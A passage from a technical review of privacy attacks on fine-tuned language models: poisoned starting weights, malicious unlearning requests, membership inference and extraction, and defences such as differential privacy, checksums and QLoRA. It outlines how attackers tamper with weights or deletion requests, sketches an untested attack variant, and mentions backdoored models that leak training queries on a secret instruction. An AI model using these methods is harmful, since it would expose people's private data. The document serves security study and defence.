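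TC-UMIA also worked on Pythia-70m, a small language model trained to classify sentences by sentiment. The attack sorted 73.7% of records correctly after retraining and 68.5% after gradient ascent. But the model was 99% accurate on its training sentences and only 46% accurate on new ones, so it had overfitted badly and was easy to attack.

### Who forgets, when, and whose data is at risk

All of these attacks on retained data concern records that the model had learned before the deletion. Unlike them, the attack by Rashid and colleagues is meant to make the model leak more of what it learns later.

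Existing classifications barely cover that purpose. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* sorts privacy attacks by whether the victim's data was deleted or retained. It includes models that someone fine-tunes after unlearning, but only because fine-tuning can bring the deleted data back. The victim's records in Rashid and colleagues' attack fit neither group, because the model hadn't been trained on them when the unlearning happened.

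The following table sorts the attacks by who runs the forgetting, when they do so and what suffers.

| Attack | Who runs the forgetting | When | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning before release (Rashid and colleagues) | The attacker | Before the victim's private training | Privacy of data the victim adds later |
| Mislabelled or false records (Tramèr and colleagues) | Nobody | No forgetting; the false records are present during training | Privacy of other records in the same dataset |
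| Requests that damage accuracy or knowledge (Jasiorski and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | The operator | After training | The model's answers |
| Requests that distort reasoning (Chen and colleagues) | The operator | After training | Answers to chosen questions |
| Requests that activate a backdoor (Arazzi and colleagues) | The operator | After training on poisoned data | Answers to inputs with the trigger |
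| Removing the most exposed records (privacy onion effect) | The operator | After training | Privacy of retained data |
| Comparing models before and after (*Dual-View Inference Attack*; Fu and colleagues) | The operator | After training | Privacy of retained data, and of deleted data with TC-UMIA |
| Bringing deleted data back by fine-tuning | The operator | After training, before the fine-tuning | Privacy of deleted data |

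None of the studies in the table tests whether an outsider could use deletion requests to expose records that the operator adds in a later round of training. If a company used gradient ascent and didn't check what it was deleting, someone could submit garbled copies of texts they expected it to train on next, and the company would carry out the poisoning step itself.

Checking deletion requests against the training data would stop this, unless the attacker had contributed the garbled copies beforehand. The model would then learn the copies and later unlearn them, and the two steps might largely cancel out. In that case, the attack would work only if unlearning made the model give the copies a lower probability than if it had never seen them, which gradient ascent can easily do.

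## Defences and the limits of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can affect a trained model, even if someone has poisoned the starting weights. How much it protects people depends on a setting the victim chooses, and some common choices guarantee very little. Most other defences try to block one step of the attack, such as the download or the queries, and offer no comparable guarantee.

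### How private training works

In ordinary training, a text with an unusually large gradient can move the weights a long way, and an attacker may be able to detect the effect later. The standard private method, DP-SGD, prevents this by changing each training step:

1. Compute the gradient for each text in the batch separately.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that is longer than a limit *C* to length *C*.
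3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* to every coordinate.
4. Update the weights with the result.

Clipping limits how far one text can move the weights, and the added noise hides movements of that size. If the unlearning attack works by making private texts produce larger gradients, clipping removes much of that advantage.

The guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. For any set *S* of models that the training procedure *M* might produce,

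$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller budget ε gives stronger protection. The other term, δ, is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001.

The differential privacy proof uses only the clipping limit, the amount of noise, the share of records in each batch and the number of steps. It assumes nothing about the starting weights, so it covers poisoned ones. It also covers an attacker who sees the model after every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that this level of access is not always realistic.

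The differential privacy guarantee holds only if the starting weights are the same whether or not a given record is in the private data. The attack by Rashid and colleagues meets this condition because the attacker treats members and non-members alike. If someone had trained the starting weights on the victim's own records, private fine-tuning could not undo any leakage from those weights.

### From epsilon to a limit on the attacker

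To apply the guarantee to membership inference, let *S* be all the models for which the attacker would flag a certain record as a member. Then

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Ignoring δ, the guarantee also limits the AUC to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
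| 3 | 20 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 22,026 | no useful limit | 0.99995 |

With a privacy budget of 1, an attacker who wrongly flags five of 500 non-members can expect to identify at most about 14 of 500 members. With a budget of 10, the first formula limits the attacker's success only if they wrongly flag fewer than one in 22,026 non-members.

The differential privacy guarantee applies to single records. If the same secret appears in *k* records, the factor in the guarantee grows from e^ε to e^(kε), and δ grows too. Ten copies of a letter under a privacy budget of ε = 1 therefore have about as little protection as one copy under ε = 10.

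### The unlearning attack against private training

Rashid and colleagues repeated their attack on a victim who fine-tuned with DP:

| | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, clean start | 101.1 | 96.8 | 67.5 |
| AUC, clean start, plain loss | 0.506 | 0.516 | 0.682 |
| AUC, poisoned start, auxiliary-text score | 0.533 | 0.545 | 0.752 |
| AUC, poisoned start, clean-model score | 0.612 | 0.640 | 0.862 |
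| Texts extracted, clean start | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Texts extracted, poisoned start | 4 | 5 | 19 |

The paper doesn't name the model or dataset used in its DP experiment. The perplexity without DP fits only GPT-Neo on news, which reached 64.3 in the main experiments. But in those experiments, the attacker extracted 79 texts from the clean model, compared with 8 here, and plain loss gave an AUC of 0.745. The extraction and AUC results without DP are closer to those for Llama 2 with LoRA on news, where the attacker extracted 6 texts and the AUC was 0.673. The DP experiment therefore probably used GPT-Neo on news with LoRA or some other light form of fine-tuning.

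With a budget of 10, the fairer comparison uses the auxiliary-text score, which orders candidates as plain loss does. On that basis, the AUC rises from 0.506 without poisoning to 0.533 with it, which is about one and a half standard errors with 500 members and 500 non-members. The clean-model score gives a higher AUC of 0.612 on the poisoned model, but it might also have beaten 0.506 on a clean model, and the study doesn't report that result.

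Even the figure of 0.612 hardly helps to identify anyone. At a 1% false positive rate, the clean-model score identified seven of the 500 members after poisoning, while plain loss identified 13 without poisoning. DP stopped most extraction, reducing it from 19 texts to four.

### Does private training ruin the model?

Rashid and colleagues write that DP makes the model almost unusable even with a budget of 50, and conclude that it can't defend against their attack without a large loss of quality. Perplexity did rise by half in their test. But raising the budget from 10 to 50, which allows much less noise, improved perplexity only from 101.1 to 96.8. If noise were the main problem, we would expect a much bigger improvement. The clipping, or settings that don't suit private training, may have raised perplexity more than the noise did. For example, a larger batch reduces the effect of the noise,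 because the algorithm adds the same amount to each batch however many texts it contains. Rashid and colleagues don't report the batch size or the learning rate for this test.

*PreCurious* suggests that how much DP worsens a model's performance depends heavily on the starting model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with adapters on financial news. When they started from a clean model, perplexity rose from 30.4 without DP to 68.6 with a privacy budget of 1, which is worse than in the unlearning study. When they started from a model they had already trained on similar texts, perplexity rose from 23.2 without DP to 25.9 with DP.

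An honest developer could use the same approach as the attack. For example, a hospital could first train a model normally on published medical articles and then train it with differential privacy on its patients' letters. The hospital would still have to check that the private training improved the model, since the earlier training might account for nearly all of its quality.

A single test with few reported settings is too little to support the conclusion that differential privacy can't work. Both studies also used old models, and GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so neither is a good guide to the trade-offs of private fine-tuning today.

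### Crafted weights can use up most of the budget

Developers often accept privacy budgets of 8 or more because they expect real attacks to reveal far less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker who designs the starting weights can close most of that gap. They altered a small image classifier so that one unit responded strongly to a single target image and no other. Whenever a batch includes the target, nearly all of the target's clipped gradient falls on a few known weights, which no other image changes. After fine-tuning, the attacker submits the target and uses the model's output to estimate how far those weights have moved.

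In their experiment with a budget of 8, training took about 15,600 steps, and the target was in about 156 of the batches. Its pushes add up to about 156*C*. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation over the whole run is only about 125*C*. To flag just 1% of non-members by mistake, the attacker needs a cutoff of about 291*C*. Even this purpose-built attack would then find only roughly 14% of members, although the formula with ε sets no useful limit at this false positive rate.

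The attack's leakage comes much closer to the limit guaranteed by differential privacy at extreme cutoffs, where the attacker wrongly flags perhaps one non-member in ten million. Feng and Tramèr calculated that the leakage there corresponds to 64% of a privacy budget of 1 and 72% of a budget of 8. With a budget of 8, members are about 300 times as likely as non-members to be flagged, compared with the guaranteed maximum of about 3,000 times.

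These figures are calculated from a formula, not measured in repeated attacks. The classifiers reached only 36% to 52% accuracy on ten classes, and there was no test on a language model. Unlearning noisy copies doesn't concentrate a text's gradient on a few weights, so it should use much less of the privacy budget. But a victim can't know which attack a stranger has built into a model, so it seems wise to choose a budget that would be acceptable even if the attacker used all of it.

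Audits of private training support this. An auditor trains many models with and without a certain record, attacks them, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), the auditors chose the worst starting weights they could find. With only query access and ordinary datasets, they measured leakage much closer to the theoretical limit than earlier audits had. They used shallow models because such an audit usually requires training hundreds of models.

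*It's Our Loss* (2024) is a theoretical paper that constructs a loss function for which the privacy guarantee can't be improved, even if the attacker sees only the final model. The function is artificial, but someone who supplies the frozen part of a model partly determines how the loss depends on the weights the victim trains. Keeping the intermediate models secret may therefore add no protection.

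### Extraction with a budget of 0.05

In *PreCurious*, Liu and colleagues report extracting three email addresses from a model that the victim had fine-tuned with a privacy budget of only 0.05, which seems to contradict the guarantee of differential privacy. But if an address appears in only one record, training on that record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.05, apart from δ, so private fine-tuning on that record is very unlikely to have revealed the address.

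One possible explanation is that people use the same email address in many messages. If an address appears in 100 records, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, instead of 1.05.

The starting weights are a more important explanation. In this test, the attacker had warmed the model up on redacted copies of the victim's emails, so the weights depended on the private data and broke the condition described earlier. Redacted emails can still contain names and signatures. Someone who sees "Jane Doe" at the end of a message and knows how the company forms its addresses can often guess the redacted address. DP limits only the leakage that fine-tuning adds, so it doesn't protect information that the redacted emails already revealed.

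The way successes were counted may also have helped. The exposure threshold was 47 bits because every string of ten letters counted as a possible address. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a model that has learned the sender's name could rank the right address very highly without having been trained on it. The estimate also relies on extending a fitted curve far beyond the sampled strings.

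They compared the result with a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, and no secret passed the threshold in that model. Comparing it with the tampered model before fine-tuning would be more informative. If the three addresses already passed the threshold in that model, the leak came from the redacted emails. The experiment is a good reason not to publish documents with only the obvious identifiers removed, as they also conclude, but it isn't evidence that the guarantee failed.

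The other results under DP are weak too. On financial news with a privacy budget of 0.05, the membership AUC was 0.535 from the tampered start and 0.520 from the clean one. Both are above the theoretical maximum of about 0.51, but the reported percentages imply only 349 members, so the standard error is about 0.02. When the models generated text freely, 92% of the two-token sequences from the tampered model appeared in the private data, compared with 66% for the clean one. For 50-token sequences, where matches matter much more, the clean model had slightly more matches, 21% against 18%.

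### Checking where the weights came from

The attack fails if the victim never downloads the poisoned model. Wen and colleagues recommend that the developers of large models publish checksums and that users insist on them. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code. Comparing checksums exposes an altered copy uploaded under a similar name. It also exposes a file replaced by someone who broke into the repository, as long as the victim got the original checksum from somewhere else. Liu and colleagues add that users should check the download link and watch for tools that automatically install a higher version.

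A checksum proves only that a file is the one its publisher released, so it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. It also doesn't help when a contractor was hired to change the weights. The original developer has no checksum for the many compressed and adapted versions of well-known models that unaffiliated developers upload. Someone who needs a compressed model can avoid this problem by downloading the original and compressing it themselves.

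### Testing the model before and after fine-tuning

A victim can also test a downloaded model before giving it any private data. Liu and colleagues ran their own three checks on their tampered models and found small differences from the clean model. The warmed-up model correctly completed 4.9% of the private emails, and the clean model 3.6%. On financial news, the warmed-up model completed three texts (0.86%) and the clean model two (0.57%). The deliberately weakened model completed none, so it looked safer than the clean one, though its perplexity gap of 12.9 on emails would have been suspicious.

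Zhang and colleagues considered a test for models that repeat their training queries when given a secret instruction. The victim asks for the queries in ordinary words and checks whether the model is unusually good at producing them. The researchers report that neither this test nor longer fine-tuning worked well enough as a defence.

The classifiers described earlier that recognise unlearned models may be more promising against the unlearning attack, if they can detect unlearning this light. General security tests are unlikely to be enough. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages and found that a defence built for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another.

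The victim can test for leaks more easily after fine-tuning, because they know which records they used. They can hold back some similar records from training, run a membership attack on their own model and refuse to release it if it leaks too much. This works whatever the cause of the leak, but only for leaks that the victim's attack can find. The test could also miss a targeted attack. If the attacker unlearned copies of 500 of the 20,000 training texts, a random sample of 500 training texts would include only about 12 of them.

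### Changing how the model is trained

An attacker can't control how the victim fine-tunes, so the victim may be able to reduce the leakage at that stage. Wen and colleagues provide the best comparison of such measures, which they tested on the small GPT-Neo they had poisoned by making it memorise personal records. The table shows the share of targeted members they identified at a 1% false positive rate. The measures in the last four rows change how the finished model answers queries.

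| Measure | Clean start | Poisoned start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Noisy embeddings | 4.8% | 72.5% |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| 8-bit QLoRA | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Watermarked answers | 4.8% | 71.3% |
| Only the five most probable tokens shown | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits after training | 4.9% | 69.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 4.5% | 15.0% |

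Noisy embeddings, which add random noise to the model's representation of each word during training, did not reduce the model's quality here, but most of the leak remained. QLoRA reduced the leak far more. With 4-bit QLoRA, the poisoned model leaked no more than a clean model with full fine-tuning. However, its perplexity was about 27% higher than after full fine-tuning, and it still leaked three times as much as a clean model trained with 4-bit QLoRA.

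LoRA and QLoRA also removed most of the attacker's gain from unlearning, but neither is reliable against every attack. Training fewer weights doesn't by itself protect the data. When Liu and colleagues trained only the top layers of GPT-2 on medical texts, the attack's AUC was 0.566 from a clean start and 0.988 from a warmed-up one. They also trained on company emails using LoRA with strong weight decay, which keeps the weights small to reduce overfitting. At a 10% false positive rate, the attacker still identified 86% of members from the tampered start and 38% from the clean one.

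Removing repeated passages from the private data is worthwhile because repetition greatly increases extraction and weakens the protection that differential privacy gives a secret. But removing them doesn't cancel the effect of tampering. When Liu and colleagues removed every repeated sequence of ten tokens from financial news, the tampered model still leaked more than a clean model trained on the original data. Perplexity also rose. The shortened texts became easier to identify if the attacker could guess what they looked like, probably because the victim was training on less data and the remaining texts were more unusual.

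The victim can defend against the attack that recovers users' queries by training on the answers alone. This may require changing a setting, because Zhang and colleagues note that several training tools, including Hugging Face's TRL, also train on the queries by default.

### Limiting what users can see

A victim who has already fine-tuned a poisoned model can still restrict its outputs. Withholding all probabilities blocks the membership game, but returning only the five most probable tokens is much less effective. This roughly halved the success rate in the table, and Wen and colleagues point out that some services let users adjust the scores of individual tokens, which an attacker can use to recover the hidden probabilities.

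Rounding the finished model's weights to 4 bits reduced the leak more, but it raised perplexity by nearly half. That is about the same loss of quality as Rashid and colleagues found with differential privacy, and rounding provides no privacy guarantee.

Extraction needs only the model's replies, so a victim might also limit the number of requests. This would hinder an attacker who must sample thousands of replies to recover unknown queries, but it would hardly affect the unlearning-based extraction attack, which needs just one request per known opening.
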